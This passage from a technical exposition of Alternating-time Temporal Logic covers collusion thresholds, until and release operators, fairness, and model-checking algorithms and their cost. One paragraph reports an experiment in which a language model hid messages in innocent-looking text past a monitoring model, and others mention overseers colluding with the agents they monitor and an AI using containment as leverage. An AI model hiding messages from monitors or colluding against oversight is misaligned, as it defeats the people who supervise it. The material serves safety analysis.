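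The requirement that no group of up to k agents can force harm is a conjunction, with one part for each such group:

⋀ ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm, for all coalitions A with at most k members.

At the crossing, where the harm is a crash, this is true for k = 1 and false for k = 2. The system's collusion threshold is the largest k for which it is true.

Monotonicity reduces the number of groups the engineer must check. If a group of three cannot force harm, no smaller group within it can, and in a system of ten agents every smaller group is part of some group of three. The engineer needs to check only the 120 groups of exactly three, not all 176 groups of at most three, counting the empty one. The saving is modest, and the number of groups still grows quickly, reaching about 155 million with thirty agents and k = 15.

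Regularity can eliminate many more checks. Suppose one of the ten agents is a monitor that can prevent harm by itself, so that ⟨⟨monitor⟩⟩G¬harm is true. Then no group without the monitor can force harm, and only the 36 groups of three that include the monitor remain to be checked. In these groups, an overseer colludes with the systems it oversees.

### Enforcing an outcome and being unable to avoid it

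Even if none of the 120 groups can force harm, the seven agents outside a group may be unable to prevent it, just as neither robot in the corridor can prevent a collision. In ATL, the formula ⟦A⟧ψ expresses the weaker claim that A cannot avoid ψ. It is short for ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬ψ and means that whatever strategies A adopts, at least one resulting run satisfies ψ. Each part of the collusion formula, ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm, is equivalent to ⟦A⟧G¬harm. By regularity, if A can enforce ψ, then the agents outside A cannot avoid it.

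Alur and colleagues use a game of the same form as the corridor to show that the converse is false. In state q, two players simultaneously choose move 1 or move 2, and there are four possible next states.

| | Player 2: move 1 | Player 2: move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: move 1 | p | not p |
| Player 1: move 2 | not p | p |

Here ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X p is false and ⟦2⟧X p is true. Player 1 cannot enforce p because no single move of player 1's guarantees p against both of player 2's moves. Player 2 cannot avoid p because, for each of player 2's moves, player 1 has a move that makes p true, and it need not be the same move each time. Pauly calls these two kinds of power α-effectivity and β-effectivity.

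In their introduction, Alur and colleagues conflate two claims that differ in the same way. They write that ⟦a⟧Gφ means that all the players other than a can together enforce Gφ. Their formal definition makes it short for ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F¬φ, the weaker claim that a alone cannot force φ to fail. Their own game shows the difference if we add the label p to q and let the system stay forever in whichever state it enters next. Player 2 cannot force p to fail, so ⟦2⟧Gp is true by the formal definition. But player 1 cannot keep p true, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Gp is false. An engineer who relied on the introduction could mistake a proof that no agent can cause harm alone for a proof that the other agents can prevent it.

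The introduction's reading is correct for turn-based structures, in which only one agent has a choice in each state. For the goal F p, let W be the set of states from which A can force the system to reach p. Now consider a state outside W.

1. If a member of A has the choice there, every next state is outside W. Otherwise that member could move into W, and A could force p from there.
2. If an agent outside A has the choice, at least one next state is outside W. Otherwise A could force p whatever that agent did.

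The agents outside A can therefore keep the system out of W forever, and p never happens. So from every state, either A can enforce F p or the others can enforce G¬p. This property is called determinacy, and Alur and colleagues cite older theorems that extend it to the other conditions on runs. The argument fails when agents move simultaneously, because there may be no single agent who can decide what happens next. In w, for instance, robot 1 cannot guarantee that it gets across, and robot 2 cannot guarantee that it stops robot 1.

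To guard against collusion, a cautious engineer might therefore want the stronger requirement that, for every group of k agents, the remaining agents can enforce G¬harm. The crossing meets this requirement for k = 1, since either robot can prevent a crash, but the corridor does not. By monotonicity, it is again enough to check groups of exactly k, because smaller groups leave more agents to prevent the harm.

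Even this stronger requirement has a gap, because the seven agents outside a group of three may need different strategies depending on which three are colluding, and they may not know which three those are. A remedy would be to require a single strategy for each of the ten agents such that any seven who follow theirs prevent harm whatever the other three do. Enqvist and Goranko have an operator that can express this. It assigns a goal to every coalition and requires one set of strategies, one per agent, in which the strategies of each coalition's members secure that coalition's goal.

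Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, argues that making an AI system unable to force a breach may not be enough to contain it, because the system might still be able to guarantee that there is no breach and could use that power as leverage. Wang's stricter condition, "full inability", is that a coalition can enforce neither φ nor ¬φ. Each robot in the corridor is fully unable to determine whether they collide in the next step, though together they can enforce either outcome. That makes full inability a strange general goal for safety. At the crossing, it would take away each robot's power to rule out a crash, which is what protects the robot. The condition suits cases in which an agent might threaten to stop preventing a harm. Another of Wang's categories is more useful for emergency stops, where each of several monitors can trigger a shutdown but none can guarantee that no shutdown happens,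 because another monitor may trigger one.

### Agreeing on a joint strategy

If ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F(done1 ∧ done2) is true, a suitable pair of strategies exists, but the robots still have to settle on the same pair. The crossing has two obvious plans, "robot 1 first" and "robot 2 first". If each robot follows the plan in which it goes first, they collide. If each follows the plan in which the other goes first, both wait forever. These failures happen even though the robots share a goal and either plan would work if both followed it. ATL's definition avoids the problem by assuming that the whole coalition's strategies are chosen together, as if one planner controlled all its members.

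Hammond and colleagues use the term miscoordination for failures like this, in which agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal. They list incompatible strategies as one form, and communication and shared conventions among the possible remedies. At the crossing, a rule giving robot 1 priority would be enough if both robots had it. Agreement is even harder when the agents see different parts of the situation.

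So a formula saying that a coalition can do something useful may be true even if its members would fail to coordinate in practice. The engineer also has to show that the members will choose matching strategies, for example because the same designer installed those strategies. For collusion, assuming perfect coordination is cautious. If no perfectly coordinated group of three can force harm, a badly coordinated group of three cannot force it either, though its members may still cause it by accident. If the formula is false because some group could force harm with perfect coordination, that group may be unable to coordinate in practice, so the result may be a false alarm.

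It would be risky to dismiss such an alarm just because the agents have no open channel between them. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which one language model hid a message in innocent-looking text for another model to decode, while a third model monitored them. GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, got its messages through undetected 26% of the time. Agents may not need messages at all, since a common cause can align their choices. For instance, two copies of the same program might both apply the rule that the robot with the lower serial number goes first.

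### Searching for a coalition

In ATL, the engineer has to name each coalition in advance, and may not know which ones to name. Catta, Ferrando and Malvone address this in *Coalition Alternating-time Temporal Logic* with a variant called CATL. Its operator ⟨⟨≤n⟩⟩ψ means that some coalition of at most n agents can enforce ψ, so the collusion requirement for three agents becomes ¬⟨⟨≤3⟩⟩F harm. Each new operator abbreviates a list of ordinary ATL claims joined by "or", so ATL can express everything CATL can, though the ATL version can be exponentially longer.

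CATL also has operators for "some coalition of at least n agents" and "some coalition that includes the agents in Γ and excludes those in Δ". Monotonicity limits their usefulness. If some coalition of at least three agents can enforce ψ, so can the coalition of all agents, so Catta and colleagues replace the "at least" operator with one for that coalition. They do not simplify the second operator, but for the same reason it is enough to check the coalition of all agents outside Δ, as long as Γ and Δ don't overlap. Only the "at most n" operator requires searching through different coalitions.

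Catta and colleagues built their method into MCMAS, a program for checking strategic formulas. The user sets a minimum and a maximum size for the coalition and can require two agents to be in the same coalition or forbid it, for example because they are too far apart to work together. The program then generates every permitted coalition, checks the formula for each, and returns those for which it is true. Given the crossing and the goal F crash, it could return only the coalition of both robots. A user who had forbidden the two robots to be in the same coalition would get no result, and might wrongly conclude that nobody can force a crash.

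## How do until conditions separate what is possible from what is forced?

A program such as MCMAS can find out which coalition can bring about a goal, but there are several grades between "this could happen" and "this must happen". The table shows four different operators in front of the condition ¬crash U done1, which means that there is no crash until robot 1 is across.

| Grade | Formula | At w | Strategy or counter-run |
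|---|---|---|---|
| Possible: all agents together can bring it about | ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(¬crash U done1) | true | Robot 1 goes while robot 2 waits, so the run begins w, d1. |
| Unavoidable: robot 2 cannot avoid it | ⟦2⟧(¬crash U done1) | true | If robot 2's first move is to wait, robot 1 goes. If it is to go, robot 1 waits and then crosses from d2. |
| Enforceable: robot 1 can enforce it | ⟨⟨1⟩⟩(¬crash U done1) | false | If robot 1's strategy ever has it go in w, robot 2 goes at that step and they collide. Otherwise robot 2 also waits, and the run is w, w, w, … |
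| Forced: every run satisfies it | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(¬crash U done1) | false | The run w, c, c, c, … violates it. |

As with F done1, robot 1 has a good answer to each strategy of robot 2, but no single answer to all of them.

Each grade implies the weaker ones, whatever condition ψ we choose.

- Forced implies enforceable by coalition monotonicity, since the empty coalition is a subset of every coalition.
- Enforceable implies unavoidable by regularity: if robot 1 can enforce ψ, robot 2 cannot enforce ¬ψ.
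- Unavoidable implies possible. Take any strategy of robot 2, such as waiting for ever. Since robot 2 cannot avoid ψ, some run in the outcome set satisfies ψ. The two robots can produce that run together by making the moves it contains.

The same proofs work when we replace robot 1 with any coalition A and robot 2 with the remaining agents. None of the implications can be reversed, since each converse has a counterexample at state w.

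| Condition | Possible | Unavoidable for robot 2 | Enforceable by robot 1 | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F crash | yes | no | no | no |
| ¬crash U done1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| G¬crash | yes | yes | yes | no |
| G¬(crash ∧ done1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last condition holds on every run because no state has both labels.

### What CTL leaves out

CTL has only the quantifiers ∃ and ∀, so it can express "possible" and "forced" but neither of the grades between them. In the original version of the crossing, for example, robot 2 cannot avoid ¬crash U done1, but robot 1 cannot enforce it. With the fast sensor described earlier, robot 1 can do the opposite of robot 2 within the same step, and so can enforce the condition.

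Suppose instead that robot 2 has the fast sensor and uses it to copy robot 1. They collide if robot 1 goes, and neither moves if it waits. Robot 2 can therefore keep the condition from being met, so the condition is possible but not forced. All three crossings have the same runs, so every CTL formula has the same truth value in all three. In each, CTL can establish only that robot 1 might or might not get across safely.

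The number of grades depends on how the agents interact. When they take turns, determinacy makes "unavoidable" and "enforceable" equivalent, which leaves three grades. With a single agent there are only two grades, and Alur and colleagues note that ATL is then identical to CTL.

### What "until" adds to "always" and "eventually"

G¬crash can hold even if robot 1 never gets anywhere, and F done1 can hold whatever happens on the way. "Until" (U) connects the two by requiring one condition to last until another comes true. We can define F and G from U, but no combination of F and G can replace U in general.

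At this crossing, ¬crash U done1 and F done1 hold on the same runs, because a crash is permanent. If the robots could back away from a collision and try again, the run w, c, w, d1, … would satisfy F done1 but violate ¬crash U done1.

U differs from the English word "until" in a way that matters for safety. The formula p U q requires p to hold before q happens, but not at the moment q happens. The stop-button condition ¬harm U stopped is therefore true of a machine that injures someone in the same step that it stops. The condition ¬harm U (stopped ∧ ¬harm) excludes this case.

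In English, "the red light is on until the green light is on" suggests that the red light then goes off, but the formula allows it to stay on. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how students and researchers understood LTL and found that some in both groups thought the red light had to go off. They began the project after two of them heard a robot planning talk whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

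### Reaching a goal safely

Suppose that a delivery robot, A, should reach its goal and stay safe. Three formulas look like reasonable translations:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G safe ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F goal: A can stay safe for ever, and A can reach the goal.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(safe U goal): A can reach the goal and stay safe on the way.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(G safe ∧ F goal): A can reach the goal and stay safe for ever, with one strategy.

The third formula implies the other two. Three small models show that all three formulas differ. The robot starts in s, the goal is g, and u is the only unsafe state.

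| Model | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G safe ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F goal | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(safe U goal) | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(G safe ∧ F goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From s, stay or go to u. From u, go to g and remain there. | true | false | false |
| From s, go to g. From g, go to u and remain there. | false | true | false |
| From s, stay or go to g. From g, go to u and remain there. | true | true | false |

In the first model, the danger lies on the only route to the goal. The robot can stay safe by not setting out, or reach the goal by passing through the danger, but it cannot do both with one strategy. In the second model, the robot reaches the goal safely and then comes to harm, which safe U goal allows because it places no condition on what happens afterward. In the third model, the robot can also choose to stay in s. It then has every ability the first two formulas describe but still cannot both make the delivery and stay safe.

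Until conditions don't rule out harm after the goal is reached, which is easy to overlook. A robot satisfies ¬harm U stopped even if it stops on a railway line and is still there when the train comes. Control engineers have the same problem with "reach-avoid" games, in which a controller has to steer a system to a target while avoiding obstacles. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) points out that these games don't guarantee safety after the system reaches the target.

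The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(G safe ∧ F goal) belongs to ATL\*, but it doesn't put one temporal operator inside another, and Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, report that every formula of this simpler kind, known as ATL+, has an equivalent in ATL. Here the equivalent is

⟨⟨A⟩⟩(safe U (goal ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G safe)).

A has to get safely to a goal state from which it can stay safe. If A can do this, it achieves both aims by following one strategy to that state and then switching to another that keeps it safe. Conversely, if a single strategy achieves both aims, every run reaches the goal safely and the rest of the strategy keeps A safe from there, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G safe is true at that point.

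In *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) prove a counterpart for continuous motion against a hostile disturbance, up to a fixed finishing time. They give each state a score, which is positive if the controller can complete the task from there. To find the score for "reach the target and always avoid the obstacles", they solve an ordinary reach-avoid game whose target includes only the original target states from which the controller can keep avoiding the obstacles.

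They also show that splitting a task in this way can fail when the rules change at the goal. In their counterexample, the disturbance alone moves a point along a line. The point must pass a checkpoint that opens twice, early and late, and then reach a final target. Between the two openings, there is an obstacle on the lower part of the line, which counts only if the point has already passed the checkpoint.

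The task always succeeds. If the point moves up so fast that it misses the late opening, it also clears the obstacle, so its pass through the early opening counts. Otherwise it can use the late opening, when the obstacle has gone. But at the early opening nobody can guarantee the rest of the task, because the disturbance could still push the point down into the obstacle. So on the fast upward run, the point is never at an open checkpoint with the rest of the task guaranteed.

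An engineer can't always replace a two-stage goal with "reach a state from which the second stage is guaranteed". Hirsch and colleagues prove that the replacement works if postponing the change from the first stage to the second never makes the whole task easier. Staying safe throughout meets this condition because the same constraint applies in both stages.

### Strong and weak until

The operator U is also called strong until, because p U q requires q to happen. Weak until, written W, drops that requirement. *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (2021) gives the usual definition:

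p W q = (p U q) ∨ G p.

The formula p W q is true when either p holds until q happens or p holds forever. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, it is the safety part of p U q.

At the crossing, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩(¬crash W done1) is true because robot 1 can wait forever and never crash. The strong version is false. An engineer who proved the weak version but mistook it for the strong one would install a robot that might never move.

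The weak version is right for some rules, such as "no deployment until approval". A developer who never gets approval and never deploys has obeyed this rule, so the correct condition is ¬deployed W approved. Under the strong condition, ¬deployed U approved, this developer would have broken the rule. If the strong condition were true on every run, approval would be inevitable and the regulator would have no power to refuse it.

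The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(¬deployed W approved) means that nobody can deploy the system before approval. If the regulator replaces ∅ in the brackets, the formula means that the regulator can prevent this but might not. Neither formula covers what happens after the first approval, so both allow the developer to keep the system running after the regulator withdraws approval.

People often confuse U and W. When Greenman and colleagues asked whether a particular run satisfied a formula, reading U as W was the most common mistake in every group. It accounted for 29 wrong answers in a class of 57 students, 9 in a later group of 11, and 2 among 29 researchers, who each answered only a few of the questions.

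### Why ATL needs "release"

The original version of ATL has only X, G and U. Weak until looks easy to add, since its definition uses nothing but U, G and "or". But ATL does not allow "or" between a coalition operator and its temporal operators, and the obvious way around this doesn't work:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p U q) ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p

is a stronger claim than ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p W q). Suppose that a developer's system goes live automatically when the regulator approves it, and that the regulator may approve it at any time or never. Every run satisfies ¬deployed W approved, so the developer can enforce that condition by doing anything at all. But the developer cannot enforce ¬deployed U approved, because approval may never come, and cannot enforce G¬deployed, because it may. The regulator decides which of the two comes true.

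Logicians usually discuss this problem using the release operator, R. The condition p R q means that q holds up to and including the moment when p happens, or forever if p never happens. Release is the dual of until, so p R q is the same as ¬(¬p U ¬q). Release and weak until can each be defined using the other. For example, p W q is the same as q R (p ∨ q).

Laroussinie and colleagues proved that no formula built from X, G and U is equivalent to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p R q). Their proof uses the weak-until condition a W b and a two-player game with a ladder of states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. In each of these states, player 1 has three moves, and player 2 can answer any of them by moving the game down one rung. Player 1 cannot enforce a W b from the bottom, so it cannot do so from any rung.

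Each state sᵢ also has a twin, s′ᵢ, in which player 1 has a fourth move. By playing it every time, player 1 can enforce a W b. Yet no formula of length i or less that uses only X, G and U distinguishes sᵢ from s′ᵢ. The proof is by induction on the length of the formula, and it shows that the fourth move never helps with such a formula:

- For "until", the fourth move may leave the game in s′ᵢ for ever. It can therefore enforce p U q only if q is already true in s′ᵢ. Since q is a shorter formula, it is also true in sᵢ, where player 1 then needs no special move.
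- For "always", the fourth move may lead to the rung below by way of a state with the label b. So if it enforces G p, player 1 must be able to enforce G p from the rung below as well. In sᵢ, player 1 can then use an ordinary move that leads only to sᵢ or to the rung below.
- For "next", if p is true in every state that the fourth move can lead to, it is also true in sᵢ and in the rung below, because p is a shorter formula. The same ordinary move then works.

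The fourth move matters only for a goal that allows both endings, one where b happens and one where a holds for ever. A formula of length n equivalent to ⟨⟨1⟩⟩(a W b) would have to be true in s′ₙ and false in sₙ, and no formula of that length is. The proof needs a whole ladder rather than a single pair of states because any two states that differ on a release formula also differ on some formula, possibly very long, that uses only X.

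CTL avoids the problem because its two quantifiers are duals of each other. Since ∃ distributes over "or", some run satisfies p W q exactly when some run satisfies p U q or some run satisfies G p. The formula ∀(p R q) is equivalent to ¬∃(¬p U ¬q), which uses U instead of R. In ATL, the dual of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is ⟦A⟧, which in general doesn't describe what any coalition can enforce. When agents take turns, determinacy means that ⟦A⟧ describes what B, the coalition of all agents outside A, can enforce. Then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p R q) is equivalent to ¬⟨⟨B⟩⟩(¬p U ¬q).

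The lack of a release operator (R) in the original ATL also affects the four grades. The formula ⟦2⟧(¬crash U done1) is short for ¬⟨⟨2⟩⟩(crash R ¬done1), so the original ATL cannot in general express that an until condition is unavoidable. At the crossing we can write ⟦2⟧F done1 instead, but only because a crash there is permanent. Translating ATL+ into ATL also requires release, since (p U q) ∨ G p is an ATL+ condition.

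Making release a basic operator closes the gap. Laroussinie and colleagues do this and say it does not raise the complexity of checking formulas. Zhang, Song and Chen also include it in *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018). They say the gap arises when agents have imperfect information, but the 2008 proof already applies to agents that see the whole state.

### Fairness and the train at the gate

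Robot 1 can enforce ¬crash W done1 without any assumption about robot 2. It can enforce the strong version only under the fairness assumption that robot 2 won't wait in w for ever. Fairness assumptions come in two strengths.

- Weak fairness: if a move is available at every step from some point on, the agent makes it infinitely often.
- Strong fairness: if a move is available infinitely often, even with interruptions, the agent makes it infinitely often.

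Alur and colleagues show the difference with a train and a gate controller. In state q0, where the train is outside the gate, ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F in is false because the controller can refuse forever. We can then add a fairness assumption about the controller's move "grant", which is available only in q1, where a request is pending.

Under strong fairness the formula becomes true. The train makes a request every time it is in q0. If the controller keeps denying or delaying these requests, "grant" is available infinitely often but the controller never chooses it, which strong fairness rules out. So the controller must eventually grant a request, and the train enters.

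The formula is still false under weak fairness, which prevents the controller from leaving a request unanswered forever but allows it to deny every request immediately. Doing so gives the run q0, q1, q0, q1, …, which is weakly fair because "grant" is unavailable at every second step.

Their model of a message protocol has the same structure. A sender transmits a message, waits for an acknowledgement, and resends the message if the wrong one arrives. Weak fairness is enough to ensure that the sender and its environment both keep getting turns. But the correct acknowledgement is possible only while the sender is waiting, so they use strong fairness to rule out an environment that returns the wrong one forever.

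Fairness assumptions about outsiders help a coalition enforce liveness conditions but not safety conditions. Any violation of a safety condition is complete after finitely many steps, and the outsiders can behave fairly from then on. So if the controller cannot keep the train out without assumptions, assuming that the train is fair does not help.

Fairness constraints on a coalition's own members can even remove a guarantee. In Fair ATL, the members of a coalition may use only strategies that meet their own fairness constraints. Suppose that neither robot may wait in w for ever. Robot 1 must then eventually go even if robot 2 keeps waiting, and robot 2 can go at the same step and cause a crash. Waiting for ever was the strategy that kept each robot safe, so without it ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G¬crash, which was true before, is now false.

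Fairness assumptions can also go into the formula itself. For the train under strong fairness, this gives the ATL\* formula

⟨⟨train⟩⟩((GF request → GF grant) → F in),

where GF means "infinitely often". The train has a strategy that gets it in on every run where the controller does not refuse for ever. ATL cannot express such assumptions in general, even with release. Laroussinie and colleagues show that it has no equivalent of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩GF p, because in a model with a single agent this would give a CTL equivalent of ∃GF p, which is known not to exist.

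Someone still has to justify the strong fairness assumption. If a faulty sensor makes the controller treat the gate as permanently occupied, the assumption is false and the train has no guarantee of getting in. Testing can't determine whether the assumption holds, because fairness is a liveness condition, and a controller that has refused a million requests may still grant the next one.

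## How is a coalition formula checked against a model?

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is a claim about infinitely many possible strategies and all the runs they allow, whereas testing follows one run at a time. If the model is finite, a program can use a procedure called model checking to determine exactly whether the claim is true, without listing strategies or runs. For ATL, the program only has to compute repeatedly the states from which the coalition can control the next step.

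### The Pre operator

For any set of states S, Pre(A, S) is the set of states from which coalition A can force the next state into S. A state belongs to Pre(A, S) if the members of A have moves there that lead into S whatever the other agents do. Control engineers call these states the controllable predecessors of S.

In state w, robot 1 can force the next state into {c, d1} by going or into {w, d2} by waiting, as in Pauly's effectivity function. So w is in Pre(1, S) exactly when S contains both c and d1, or both w and d2. For example, w is not in Pre(1, {d1, d2}), because neither move guarantees that exactly one robot crosses. It is in Pre({1, 2}, {d1, d2}), because the two robots can guarantee this together.

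When A is the empty coalition, a state is in Pre(A, S) if every possible next state is in S. When A contains all agents, at least one possible next state must be in S. When agents take turns, a state where a member of A chooses the move is in Pre(A, S) if at least one possible next state is in S, and any other state is in Pre(A, S) if every possible next state is in S.

### Two loops

Alur and colleagues use Pre in two loops. The first finds the states from which A can enforce G p:

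1. Let S be the set of states where p holds.
2. Remove every state that is not in Pre(A, S), because A cannot be sure of staying inside S from there.
3. Repeat step 2 with the smaller S until nothing changes.

The second finds the states from which A can enforce p U q:

1. Let S be the set of states where q holds.
2. Add every state that is in Pre(A, S) and where p holds.
3. Repeat step 2 with the larger S until nothing changes.

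Both loops must end because the model has finitely many states, and the first loop only removes states while the second only adds them. With infinitely many states, as in Luna and colleagues' model with unlimited trains, a loop might never finish.

### Running the loops at the crossing

The condition ¬crash U (done1 ∧ done2) means "no crash until both robots are across". The goal, done1 ∧ done2, holds only in state b, and ¬crash holds in every state except c. The table shows S after each round of the until loop.

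| Coalition | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots | {b} | {d1, d2, b} | {w, d1, d2, b} | no change |
| Robot 1 | {b} | {d2, b} | no change | |
| Robot 2 | {b} | {d1, b} | no change | |
| Nobody | {b} | no change | | |

For both robots, round 1 adds d1 and d2, since from either state the remaining robot can cross. Round 2 adds w, since one robot can go while the other waits. For robot 1 alone, the check adds only d2. Robot 1 cannot force the system from d1 into b, because robot 2 decides whether to cross. Nor can it force the system from w into {d2, b}, because going might lead to c and waiting might leave the system in w.

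After k rounds, S contains exactly the states from which the coalition can force the goal within k steps, with no crash on the way. Together the robots need at most two steps to reach the goal from w. The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped sets no deadline, but an engineer who wants an emergency stop to work within five steps can run the loop for five rounds and check which states are in S.

For the condition G¬crash, the other loop starts with every state except c.

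| Coalition | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | {w, d1, d2, b} | no change | |
| Nobody | {w, d1, d2, b} | {d1, d2, b} | no change |

Robot 1 can keep the system in these four states by waiting in w, so the loop stops at once. For the empty coalition, the loop removes w because both robots may go. No crash can then happen from d1, d2 or b, so those three states remain.

### Reading off a strategy

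The loops find a strategy as well as a set of states. In the until loop, the program records the coalition's move whenever it adds a state. For the two robots, it records "robot 2 goes" in state d1, "robot 1 goes" in state d2, and one of two joint moves in state w, such as "robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits".

When the goal is to get robot 1 across, the move recorded for a new state must lead to states that were already in S when the loop added it. Staying inside the final set is not enough. Robot 1's set is {d2, b}, and waiting in d2 keeps the system in that set forever without getting robot 1 across. With G, any move that keeps the system inside the final set works, because staying there is the whole goal. For example, robot 1 can go or wait in d2 and G¬crash still holds.

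The resulting strategies need no memory, since each is a table from states to moves. Memory would not let the coalition succeed from any more states. In any state that the until loop leaves out, either p fails or every joint move by A has a reply that leads to another state outside the final set. The other agents can make such a reply at every step, whatever the coalition remembers, so there is a run on which p fails before q holds or q never holds.

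### Why the starting set matters

The until loop solves an equation that Jamroga and Penczek give in this form:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p U q) ↔ q ∨ (p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p U q)).

Coalition A can enforce the condition if q already holds, or if p holds and A can force the system into a state from which A can still enforce the condition. Logicians call a set of states that satisfies such an equation a fixed point.

The equation can have more than one solution. For robot 1 and "no crash until both are across", both {d2, b} and {w, d1, d2, b} are solutions. Robot 1 can keep the system within the larger set by waiting in w, but the system may then never reach b. The until loop builds up from the goal and stops at the smallest solution, which leaves out states where the coalition can stay within a larger solution but can't guarantee reaching the goal.

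If we instead start from the set of all states and shrink it, we get the largest solution, which is the set for weak until, ¬crash W (done1 ∧ done2). A programmer who starts the until loop from all states by mistake will therefore get a checker that correctly checks this weaker condition instead of until.

### Formulas inside formulas

When one coalition operator contains another, the program starts with the innermost formula and treats the set of states where it holds as a new label. For ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨1⟩⟩G¬crash, it first finds {w, d1, d2, b}, the states where robot 1 can avoid a crash. It then runs the G loop for the empty coalition on that set and gets {d1, d2, b}, so the full formula is false at w. For a negation such as ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩F crash, the program finds the states where robot 1 can force a crash and returns all the other states.

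The train protocol has a more instructive case. Its first formula was

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((out ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G out),

which means that whenever the train is outside without a grant, the controller can keep it out forever. The table shows the loop for the inner formula, ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G out, in the original model and in the model where the train can also "enter anyway" from q0.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
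|---|---|---|---|
| Original | {q0, q1, q2} | {q0, q1} | no change |
| With "enter anyway" | {q0, q1, q2} | {q1} | no change |

In the original model, the loop removes only q2, where the train already has a grant. The implication then holds in all four states, and so does the whole formula.

With the extra move, the inner loop also removes q0. It keeps q1, because the controller can delay the train's request forever. This is the only strategy that still works, since denying the request would send the train back to q0, from which it can enter without permission. The implication now fails in q0, and the system can get from each of the other three states to q0 in one step. The outer loop therefore removes those states too, and the formula is false in every state.

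### What a check costs

Alur and colleagues showed that a program can check an ATL formula in time proportional to m·ℓ, where m is the number of transitions in the model and ℓ is the length of the formula. Each combination of moves in each state counts as one transition, so the crossing has ten: four in w, two each in d1 and d2, and one each in c and b.

The loops as described can take longer than linear time, since they may go through all the transitions again in every round. To reach linear time, Alur and colleagues split each step in two. The coalition first picks its moves, which takes the system to an intermediate state such as "robot 1 has chosen to go", and then the other agents pick theirs. The split doesn't change which guarantees hold, because the coalition's strategy already had to succeed against every reply. The model becomes a turn-based game between two players, which can be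 solved in linear time by a known method.

Fairness assumptions and ATL\* formulas cost more. In the table, f is the number of fairness constraints, and the times leave out constant factors.

| What the program checks | Time |
|---|---|
| ATL | m·ℓ |
| ATL with weak fairness | m²·f³·ℓ |
| ATL with strong fairness | m^O(f)·ℓ |
| ATL\* | m^(2^O(ℓ)), doubly exponential in ℓ |

ATL\* formulas are slow to check because the coalition may need memory, so the program can no longer work with sets of the model's states. Instead, it translates the condition on runs into an automaton that tracks how much of the condition a run has met. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the condition. No algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in general, because the problem is complete for that time class, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in doubly exponential time.

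The explosion comes from the length of the formula, however, and the formulas in specifications are often short. For formulas of bounded length, the time is still polynomial in the size of the model. Jamroga and Penczek also report that checking ATL\* takes only polynomial space if the coalition must use memoryless strategies. But this restriction changes the question being checked, and would give the wrong answer for the robot that has to do two jobs from the same state. Strategy Logic is even harder to check.

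### Why "linear" is misleading

An algorithm that runs in time linear in the number of transitions is fast only if there are not too many of them. If ten agents each have three moves, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations of moves in a single state. A model with 1,000 such states has about 59 million transitions, and another agent with three moves triples that. A CTL checker uses only the pairs of states in which one can follow the other, and 1,000 states have at most a million such pairs.

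The number of states grows in the same way. Suppose thirty agents each control one switch and may turn it on or off at every step. Thirty short lines of code describe this system, but it has 2^30 states, about a billion, and as many combinations of moves in each state.

*On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, 2006) calls the linear-time result "perhaps misleading" because no practical checker receives a list of all the states. Engineers write models in something like a programming language, so van der Hoek and colleagues measured the computational complexity of checking relative to the length of that description. They used a simple language in which each agent controls some true-or-false variables and has a set of guarded commands, each made up of a condition and an update, such as "if x and y are both true, I may set x to false".

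Measured this way, ATL checking is complete for exponential time (EXP-complete). A program can always write out the full model and run the linear algorithm on it, which takes exponential time. Completeness means that no algorithm can do fundamentally better on every input, so none runs in polynomial time. Even checking Coalition Logic, which covers only single steps, becomes PSPACE-complete. For both logics, checking a formula against a model is then as hard as testing satisfiability, which means testing whether the formula is true in at least one model.

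Laroussinie and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which the input lists every state but describes the transitions by Boolean conditions, such as "if agent 1 goes and agent 2 waits, the next state is d1". The number of agents is not fixed. Computing Pre would be very easy if the input listed every combination of moves, but with the compact description, a single step of Pre requires deciding whether there are moves for A such that, for all moves of the others, a Boolean formula is true. They proved that ATL checking is then complete for Δ₃ᴾ, the class of problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to questions of this "there is … for all" kind.

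Jamroga and Dix had earlier placed the problem in a lower complexity class, but Laroussinie and colleagues found that the earlier algorithm handled negation incorrectly. It treated "A cannot enforce ψ" as equivalent to "the others can enforce ¬ψ". These can differ when agents move simultaneously, as in the corridor example.

| What the input contains | Cost of checking ATL |
|---|---|
| Every state and every transition | linear time |
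| Every state, with Boolean conditions for transitions | Δ₃ᴾ-complete |
| Guarded commands only | EXP-complete |

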